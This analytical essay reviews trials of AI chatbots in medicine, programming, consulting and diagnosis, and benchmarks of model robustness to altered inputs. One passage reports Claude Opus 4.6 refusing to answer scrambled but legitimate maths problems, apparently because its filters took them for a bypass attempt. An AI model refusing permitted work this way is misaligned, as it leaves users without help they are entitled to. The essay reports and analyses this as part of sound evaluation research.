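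The paper gives the average improvement as 27.57% without saying whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. The four interviewing versions averaged about 75%, so the user-led version scored about 47% if the figure is in points and about 59% if it is relative. The reported *p*-values, which measure how surprising each gap would be if the versions were equally good, fit percentage points better. If the user-led version scored 59%, *p*-values that low would require several hundred of the 517 cases to be in the user-led group, which was one of five. If it scored 47%, about 40 cases would be enough. That is less than a fifth of the sample, but the researchers prioritised conversations that ended in a list of diagnoses, which the user-led ones did not always do.

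Two features of the design could have distorted the gap, in opposite directions. Before the review, the researchers used Gemini to remove conversations that contained too little information for any diagnosis. This probably removed more failures from the user-led group, which would make interviewing look less valuable than it is. But the interviewing versions were told to give five diagnoses, while the user-led version was told only to give a list, and a shorter list is less likely to contain the right answer. List length may explain some of the improvement of more than 27 points, but probably not all of it.

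Users don't always answer a chatbot's questions. In one conversation that the doctors rated as poor, the user typed only "Fatigue". The chatbot replied with a list of questions about its duration, its severity and any other symptoms, and the user answered "Headache". The reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition. The interviewing versions could ask at most two questions at a time, which may make their questions harder to ignore.

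Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbot with doctors. For each of the 517 cases, two of the three family doctors read the conversation, with the chatbot's diagnoses blacked out, and wrote their own lists of five. The third doctor then ranked all three lists without knowing who wrote them, and put the chatbot's first in just over half of the cases. The chatbot's lists were also more likely to contain the reported diagnosis. Its advantage was greatest when the doctors were unsure of their answers. When they were confident, they did about as well as the chatbot. The comparison is a fair test of diagnosing from a transcript, but it doesn't reflect how doctors usually diagnose people, because they could not examine the patient or ask questions, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

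### Testing the same chatbot on different illnesses

Fitbit users are not typical patients. More than two-thirds of the people in the study were women, and among those who reported a diagnosis it was more than three-quarters. Breda and colleagues therefore tried the chatbot on 1,509 people from a general American survey panel, whose illnesses were quite different. An LLM judge scored both groups. The reported diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five for 72.6% of the app users and 77.7% of the survey panel. (One passage in the paper swaps these figures, but its tables agree with each other.)

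The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot works beyond Fitbit users. To see how much the mix of illnesses mattered, one can weight the app users' success rate in each of the paper's 12 illness categories by how common that category was in the survey panel. This gives 72.4%, almost exactly the app users' original score. The different mix therefore does not explain the five-point improvement, at least at the level of these broad categories.

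Success rates within the categories differed between app users and the survey panel, rising from 71% to 84% for respiratory illness and falling from 90% to 77% for mental health. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since many categories contained fewer than a hundred people, but a similar overall score can clearly hide large changes in both directions.

The way the researchers collected the information is a likely cause. The panel members filled in a long questionnaire about a recent illness for which they already had a diagnosis, and the researchers rearranged their answers to look like a chat. The panel members never talked to the chatbot. The questionnaire asked everyone about severity, timing and what made the symptoms better or worse. The result is evidence that Gemini can diagnose a different set of illnesses when it is given fairly complete answers, but the study did not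 test whether the chatbot could have got those answers from the panel members itself.

The evidence from both groups also leaves out people who stayed at home and got better, because everyone who was scored had a diagnosis from a professional. For the people left out, the question that mattered was whether they needed to see anyone.

### A correct diagnosis and a good decision

The headline figures of the two trials measure different things. SymptomAI scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, and its interviewing versions were right about three-quarters of the time. The Oxford trial scored the person's answer, and people named a relevant condition about a third of the time at best. The closest equivalent to SymptomAI's figure in the Oxford trial is how often the model mentioned a relevant condition in the chat, which was between 66% and 73%.

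Even those figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Oxford trial accepted any condition on a list drawn up by four doctors, while SymptomAI required a match with one diagnosis. They do show that SymptomAI's success doesn't address the larger part of the problem in the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues attribute the fall in that trial largely to users who gave incomplete or misleading information, but the trial's figures show that this accounts for about half of the fall at most. The rest happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

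Nobody knows what the Fitbit users did with their lists. A list of five diagnoses that includes the right one may also include four wrong ones, and the Oxford participants were poor at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. One SymptomAI user with a urinary infection got a list with that infection first, followed by a chronic bladder condition, bladder stones, an ovarian cyst and dehydration. The chatbot also told her to see someone soon. That advice was probably more useful to her than the list, but the study would have counted the answer as correct without it.

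### Preparing for an appointment

A chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment avoids some of this difficulty, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis. In October 2026 Google published a trial of one, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 866 conversations with 802 American adults who had an upcoming appointment. Both groups used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control group got an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions. The other group got one that asked about their situation, explained what was likely to happen at the appointment, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary.

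| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | Preparation chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| User felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| User felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Doctors rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Doctors rated every step safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| User raised the prepared topics at the appointment | 69.2% | 71.7% |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the last two. (Tan and colleagues describe the 16.8-point difference in feeling prepared as "16.8% higher", which is another reason to think that SymptomAI's 27.57% is in percentage points, as the two teams overlap.)

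The last row comes closest to measuring what people did, but it covers very few people. Two weeks after the chat, 59 respondents had seen a clinician, only 13 of them in the control group. Nine of those 13 had raised their prepared topics, as had 33 of the 46 in the other groups. These groups are too small to show whether the preparation chatbot made a large difference or none.

Users' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. The researchers tested only for correlations stronger than 0.3, so a weak link could exist. Still, a hospital that chose a chatbot by how well prepared its patients felt could not assume that doctors would rate that preparation highly.

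The trial by Tan and colleagues supports the claim that a chatbot with a good set of instructions beats the same chatbot without them. This is narrower than their conclusion that chatbots can safely help patients prepare, because the trial had no comparison group that prepared with pen and paper or did not prepare at all. Of the 5,960 people randomly assigned, only 1,656 started using the chatbot and 802 remained in the analysis. Doctors rated only completed conversations, and people abandoned about two in five.

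### Newer models and what users do

No trial appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with the models of 2026. Better medical knowledge alone could not have changed its findings on naming conditions much, because the models it tested already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. They had more room to improve at choosing the best response to the scenario, which they got right 56.3% of the time.

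In the SymptomAI study, Breda and colleagues gave the recorded conversations to later versions of Gemini and asked for new diagnoses, which were only slightly more accurate. A better model can't do much with information that nobody collected. The result is only a hint about newer models, because they might have collected more information if they had conducted the interviews themselves.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a newer model interviewed 100 patients of a Boston clinic up to five days before an urgent appointment. The patients talked to AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. The patients' doctors could read that list before the appointment, so it may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to score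 it.

That study had no control group, and it didn't test whether AMIE helps people decide where to go for care. Clinic staff had already checked that none of the patients needed emergency care, and all of them had an appointment. A doctor also watched every conversation and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. These precautions are sensible with real patients, but they mean the study didn't cover the situation that the Oxford trial was about, in which someone at home has to judge the advice alone.

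*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, reports that people in experiments intend to follow a chatbot's medical advice less than a doctor's, but that the evidence is largely about intentions rather than observed behaviour. The two can differ, as they did when people underestimated how often they would use AI for simple tasks. Outside medicine, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) measured a real choice after a conversation with ChatGPT-5.5: how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Neither AI nor human advice changed what people did, but this choice has no right answer.

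*Directional AI Advice* (2026) studied real medical behaviour at scale by randomly giving some patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, access to a chatbot when they booked an appointment online. It then linked the chats to the hospital's administrative and clinical records. This design can track what happens to patients without relying on their memory or opinions, but it includes only people who have already decided to see a doctor.

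Written scenarios are still the safest way to start studying the decision that comes before booking. Researchers could give the Oxford scenarios to people using a current model, have the model interview half of them and let the other half lead the conversation, and record what each person decides to do. They would need about 390 responses in each group, compared with the 600 collected in the Oxford trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 43% to 53%.

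## Randomised trials with professionals in programming, consulting and diagnosis

The people in the Oxford trial had little medical knowledge to help them judge a chatbot's suggestions. Researchers have also tested whether professionals' knowledge of their own work makes them better at telling good output from bad and at deciding when a model is worth using. The results with programmers, consultants and doctors are less reassuring than one might expect.

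### Experienced programmers in their own code

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial with programmers in early 2025. It recruited 16 developers who maintain large public software projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

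Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI for that job. If so, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All developers recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

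Fixing the list of jobs before the coin flip was important. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines might have reported a large gain. METR measured the change in time instead:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}}-1.$$

Across 246 tasks, $\Delta$ was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers were slower with AI. (The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% corrects for this.)

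The developers had expected AI to save them time. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they predicted 76 minutes with it. After the study they estimated 80, but the true figure was 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine-learning researchers 62.

These developers could tell a long task from a short one, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). They probably misjudged the effect of AI because they found out how long each task took, but never how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. The screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some of them found this less tiring, which may be why AI felt fast.

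A company that asks its programmers whether AI speeds them up could therefore get the opposite of the true answer. Experience may still be a good guide to other things, since the developers could find fault with individual pieces of code and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism about AI. The other four concern task fit: the developers already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. By contrast, a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues found a 56% speed-up when developers wrote a simple web server, a task that probably resembles many examples in the model's training data. Both results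 can be right, but a firm can't infer much from either about a medium-sized project that its staff only partly understand.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results.

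| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up results are consistent with AI making no difference. The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, because the two figures are about 2.3 standard errors apart if we treat the trials as independent. Something probably changed, but it could have been the tools or the people and tasks in the sample.

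The first problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. This removed the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some may have refused because of the money, though METR (2026) thinks their expectations of AI were the main reason.

Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer has two jobs like that, and eight others that each take five hours without AI and four and a half with it. All ten jobs would take 80 hours without AI and 40 with it, a saving of 50%. If she submits only the eight ordinary jobs, they take 40 hours without AI and 36 with it, a saving of 10%. The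 submitted jobs are still assigned fairly by coin flip, but the trial measures AI's effect only on jobs she is willing to do without it.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is and the benefit of AI looks smaller.

Finally, many developers had started using agents, programs that work through a task largely on their own. A developer who starts an agent often works on something unrelated while it runs. If the agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of her attention, it's unclear whether she should report ten minutes or sixty. The trial's time measurements were therefore least reliable for the developers who used AI most heavily, if they took part at all.

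Reweighting can't repair this, because there are no results for tasks that nobody submitted.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This is probably right for tasks that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. But the argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with, and in the first trial their estimates of its benefit were about 40 percentage points too high. METR also thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. The follow-up is reasonable evidence that the early-2025 slowdown no longer held, but very weak evidence of how much faster developers had become.

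### Later measurements from METR

METR doesn't appear to have repeated the trial. Its list of informal research, *Notes*, includes no repeat up to mid-November 2026, and its newer work uses other designs.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids asking anyone to work without AI by randomly giving participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, a script for fine-tuning a model, run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone was assigned the same task, nobody could withhold one, and counting only active time avoids some of the problems agents cause when measuring how long work takes. But the pilot can't show how much either model helps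 compared with having none. It also tests only one task, which has a clear numerical target and is the sort of work that suits current models.

Despite its own findings about self-estimates, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

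AI's effect on speed can differ from its effect on the value of work because people take on different work once AI makes it faster. In a note on task choice, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. She produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change a day without AI, and 4 of each with it.

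| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is her old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | +67% |
| How much more valuable is her day? | $\sqrt{4\times4}\div\sqrt{4\times0.8}$ | +124% |
| How much faster is her new day's work? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | +200% |

The middle row assumes that a day's value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so the engineer needs both. The tool and the engineer are the same in every row, but an evaluator who samples her work from before AI will report a third of the gain found by one who samples it afterwards. METR suspects that the tasks in its two trials fall between the old mix and the new one. The gain in value lies between the other two gains only if she knows how much AI helps with each task, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that she does.

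METR (2026) analysed records of its staff's work with coding agents and called the estimated time savings a soft upper bound on the real benefit, partly because people sometimes use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Both trials also measured the developer's time but not that of the colleague who reviews the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output rose less. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it fits another finding in METR's notes, that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests in a popular benchmark.

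### The consulting trial and the "jagged frontier"

The idea that AI can help with one task and harm a similar-looking one comes largely from a 2023 trial. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and had the rest work without it. One group of consultants did 18 tasks about inventing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders scored about 40% higher.

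The researchers designed the other exercise so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI. A short training session on GPT-4 didn't prevent the drop. Graders also tended to prefer the write-ups of consultants who had used AI, even when the recommendation was wrong.

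The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what a model can and can't do, which often doesn't match what people find hard. The trial shows that skilled people can use a model for a task beyond that boundary without noticing. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately looked for such a task. Whether GPT-4 would have helped a consultancy overall depended on how many of its projects resembled the shoe task and how many resembled the spreadsheet task.

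GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and a current one would probably read the interviews properly. Judging by Epoch's tests on its own work, performance is still uneven, but the failures have become subtler. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, most of them with older kinds of system. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains, the same split as in the consulting trial.

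### Students and specialists making diagnoses

Diagnosis is a decision task, and two trials published in 2026 reached rather different results.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students in Marburg three textbook cases of diseases that affect the joints and immune system. Half of the students used ordinary resources, mostly Google. The other half did the same, then entered the full case into GPT-4o with a standard prompt and answered again. Staff made students who left out information enter the case again, which corrected a mistake that people in the Oxford trial often made.

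Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 clinicians, most of them French and three-quarters kidney specialists, to work on up to ten complex kidney cases. Clinicians in the AI group gave an answer, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer.

| | Rheumatology | Nephrology |
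|---|---|---|
| What counted as correct | First-choice diagnosis | Any of the top three |
| Group without AI | 32.4% | 37.2% |
| AI group before the advice | about 46% | 25.4% |
| AI group after the advice | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| Model alone | 71.6% | 77.1% |

(Roemer and colleagues don't state the 46%, but it follows from their other figures. The students' average confidence was 5.2 out of 10, and it exceeded their accuracy by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

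Students with AI finished 45 points ahead of students without it, and clinicians with AI finished 20 points ahead of clinicians without it. But before they saw any advice, the students with AI were already ahead of their control group, and the clinicians with AI were behind theirs. Each AI group improved by about 32 points from its own starting point. This before-and-after comparison could overstate the benefit of the advice, because a second look at a case can help by itself and people may try less hard at first if they know help is coming. Even so, it suggests that much of the difference between 45 and 20 has little to do with how useful the advice was.

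The other striking difference is that the students beat the model working alone, while the clinicians fell 20 points short of it. Roemer and colleagues take their result as a sign of the value of collaboration between people and AI. The results for each case suggest a narrower reading. (The figures printed for the third case, lupus, repeat the overall averages, but subtraction gives 94% with AI and 41% without.)

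- On the lupus case and a rare disease of the blood vessels, GPT-4o was right in 67 of 68 attempts. The students who used it were right in 61.
- On the rheumatoid arthritis case, GPT-4o was right in only 6 of 34 attempts. The students were right in 18.

The students outperformed GPT-4o only because of one case, which it usually got wrong. The patient was 20, and GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins in childhood. The students didn't benefit from its help on this case either, since 25 of the 34 had been right before they consulted it. Two students asked it about the age limit and kept their correct answer.

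With only three cases, each one strongly affects the result. If the researchers had left out the arthritis case, they would have found that students do worse than the model alone. They would have found that the model makes students worse if all three cases had been like the arthritis one.

### Cases, users and models

In the nephrology trial, the main problem was that clinicians often didn't take good advice. They corrected only 85 (48%) of the 178 responses in which their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. By contrast, the Marburg figures imply that students corrected roughly 85% of their wrong answers on the two cases that GPT-4o handled well.

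The clinicians' caution also had benefits. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 appear to include answers for which the suggestion was also correct, so the risk from bad advice is higher than 1 in 69. The risk still looks much lower than in Marburg, where bad advice on the arthritis case led to a net loss of seven correct answers out of 25 among the students.

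These trials can't establish whether specialists resist advice and students accept it because students have less knowledge to set against it, though that may be true. In the nephrology trial, experience and specialty made no significant difference to the benefit, but the groups were too small to rule one out. The students could also question the model, and half did, while the clinicians saw a suggestion they couldn't ask about.

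Other trials that Bentegeac and colleagues describe suggest that how people receive and use advice matters a good deal. In one by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to a model did no better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups. Everett and colleagues tested two ways of building the model into the doctors' work, and accuracy rose from 75% to 82% with one and 85% with the other, while the model alone reached 90%. Qazi and colleagues first taught doctors in a lower-middle-income country how to use AI, and those with a model then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. Unlike the trial by Goh and colleagues, the nephrology trial gave its control group no other source of help, which probably made GPT-5 look more useful than it would beside a good reference book.

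The choice of model seems to explain the least. GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-4o, yet the clinicians who used GPT-5 gained less over their control group. A better model would have helped the students with the arthritis case, where the advice was bad, but it would have done little for the 93 responses that clinicians left uncorrected, because GPT-5 was already right about those.

Each of these cases had a single diagnosis to find, and the relevant findings had already been collected. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine that identified only 19 randomised trials among those using real-world data. Models beat people in a third of head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. But a study of primary care in Kenya, which Roemer and colleagues cite, found that clinicians made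 16% fewer diagnostic errors when they used AI in routine work.

The Marburg trial also measured how well the students could judge their own answers. Before they used GPT-4o, those who felt surer of a diagnosis were more likely to be right. Afterwards they were more confident on average, but their confidence no longer had any detectable relationship with whether they were right. Nearly all (97%) said they would use it again. On this evidence, feeling unsure would not help a junior doctor who had used the model decide which diagnoses need a second opinion.

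## Controlled tests on altered and rare inputs

In the Marburg trial, GPT-4o usually suggested that a 20-year-old patient had a form of arthritis that begins in childhood. The trial had only one version of the case, so nobody can tell whether the patient's age or something else in the notes misled the model. A researcher could find out by writing a second version in which the patient is 50 and everything else stays the same, then comparing the model's results on the two versions. A paired test like this keeps the task fixed and changes one feature of the input.

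Every altered item has its own original, so differences in difficulty between one case and the next cancel out. If $b$ of $n$ pairs go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, the drop in accuracy is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

If 12 of 100 pairs get worse and 4 get better, the score drops by 8 points, but that drop rests on only the 16 pairs that changed. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

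The meaning of a drop in performance depends on how the input was changed. For example, a question might give a child's weight as 20 kg and ask for a dose at 15 mg per kg, so the answer is 300 mg.

| What changes | New version | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Names, spelling, wording or dialect | "The wee one weighs 20 kg" | Still 300 mg |
| Numbers | The child weighs 24 kg | 360 mg, by the same method |
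| A rule or premise | No child may have more than 250 mg | 250 mg, after an extra step |
| Missing information | The question omits the weight | Ask for the weight |

A model that has learned only the usual solution may still answer correctly when names and numbers change, but it will fail when a new rule makes that solution wrong, a change known as concept shift. Some benchmarks also test how models handle missing information. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one, Math-RoB, that removes key data from some of its maths problems.

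### Rare answers and changed rules

Developers train language models to predict likely text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether models therefore do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Reversing the shift recovers any message, however unlikely. When GPT-4 went badly wrong, it often produced a well-known saying or quotation.

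Shift ciphers can separate the effect of a task's rarity from that of its difficulty, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A shift of 12 is much rarer, but undoing it by counting back through the alphabet takes slightly less work. If a model does much worse with 12 than with 13, difficulty can't be the reason.

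*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the probability tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and found that probability still affected its performance. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more before answering when the message was unlikely.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested language models on "counterfactual tasks", which change the usual rules of a task. One was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 35 makes 63. A model that answers 62 has added in base 10. An evaluator can check that the model interprets "base 9" correctly by asking an easier question, such as which number follows 8 (the answer is 10).

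De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, took this further by replacing digits and arithmetic signs with words. In one prompt, the coded form of 34,825 + 6,071 read "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". The prompt included the code and an instruction to do the calculation, so the right answer was 40,896. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always identified the task as addition. The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes did not, and o1 answered some of the disguised questions instead. The study used five sums at each level of disguise, repeated ten times, which is enough to show that these errors can happen but gives little evidence of how often they would happen with other sentences.

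In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues made altered tests easier to produce with GSM-Symbolic, which turned problems from the grade-school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K into templates that a computer could fill with new names and numbers. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) cites such tests as showing that models' performance varies between versions of the same problem.

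New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with full reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. The test checked the first 15 digits of each answer, far more than a school problem needs, but the gap shows how a model could choose the right method for an altered problem and still get the arithmetic wrong.

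### New numbers and new methods in MATH-Perturb

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared edits that keep a problem's solution method with edits that require a new one. Twelve PhD students produced one edit of each kind for 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Both edits altered as little text as possible and changed the answer, so a model could not score by repeating the original answer. A second student checked each new answer, and the team reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. A program graded 18 models' answers against that key.

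| Model | Original problem | Edited, same method | Edited, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, a small maths model, shows the clearest sign of memorisation. Some of the 279 problems came from MATH's training set and the rest from its test set. When the editors changed the problems but kept the solution method, MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Harder arithmetic should have lowered both scores. The stronger o1-mini scored above 93% on both sets, before and after the edits.

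The larger drops in the last column are harder to interpret, because the editors chose changes that required harder mathematics. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the chance that the three are sitting together. There are 10 such groups out of 120, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three are picked in order, and the first must be sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person therefore has to be in the middle, which leaves 20 of the 720 possible orders, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the three must be sitting together and gave the old answer, 1/12.

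Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems that it had solved in an easier version, and attributed 40% of them to this kind of reliance on the original. Since o1-mini got 21.5% of the new-method problems wrong, such reliance would account for roughly half of its 16.5-point drop from the same-method edits, and harder mathematics would account for the rest. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 errors, and the share of errors attributed to reliance was only 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

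The researchers also gave each model the original problem and its solution as an example. This helped nearly all the models when the altered problem could be solved by the same method. When the method changed, the example fixed many of the large models' mistakes but caused many new ones, so most models gained less than 5%. A hospital that gives a model an old discharge letter as a template runs a similar risk if the new patient differs in an important way.

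Scores on *MATH-Perturb* for the models of late 2026 don't appear to be public. The benchmark's website lists later additions such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. Scores on unaltered problems have little room to rise. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 MATH problems, stopped adding models after the top score reached 96.4%. The original *MATH-Perturb* test barred models from running code, because a short program can find many of the answers by trying every possibility. Many current chatbots can write and run such a program, so they might score higher without reasoning better.

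### Old failures that have gone

Changing the numbers in a familiar problem no longer causes large drops in strong models' scores, as o1-mini's results already showed, and neither do mistakes in the partial solutions they are given. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, some with a planted error. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 98% and 100% with or without the error, and Gemini's answers explicitly corrected it.

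The best models can now mostly handle scrambled text too. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or interleaving two problems letter by letter. The mathematics stayed the same, and in nearly every case the prompt explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two smaller open models lost about half their accuracy.

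Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mainly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. A refusal still fails a user with a garbled document, but it isn't evidence that the model can't do the mathematics.

Unusual layouts still caused some trouble. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99% on one year's problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Some of the open models' losses could also come from the limit on answer length, since decoding used up part of it and any answer that reached the limit counted as wrong. In a separate test, the researchers removed the decoding, quadrupled the limit and asked the models to solve several ordinary problems in one go. The open models still did worse on the last problem when others came before it.

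These results leave open whether models are still sensitive to unlikely answers. AIME problems are public, so the decoded text was probably familiar, whereas o1 had the most trouble with improbable messages. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) comes closer to testing rare answers. In it, models predicted the output of short programs, first with the original inputs and then with altered ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to about 80%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%. But when the altered inputs made the program crash, Gemini predicted a crash only 51% of the time. A crash is an unusual answer when almost every other program runs normally, though it may also be harder to work out.

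### Typing errors and a faulty answer key

Typing errors seem to be a simple way to alter a question without changing its correct answer. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered about a tenth of the words in questions from four benchmarks, either replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they also added fillers such as "um" and "you know", which had almost no effect on the smaller models tested.

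| GPT-5.4 | Unaltered | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| With reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Typing errors still matter, even for a fairly recent model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse. That may be right, but each figure is based on 400 questions, and the two modes differ by only about 4 to 5 points.

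The biggest problem is that the alterations can change numbers. Swapping two characters can turn "48 eggs" into "84 eggs", which makes the problem a different question. A careful reader would solve it for 84 and be marked wrong, because the answer key still has the result for 48. In four smaller models, 77% of previously correct GSM8K answers became wrong when the swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody can recover the original number from the altered text, but they still count these cases as reasoning failures.

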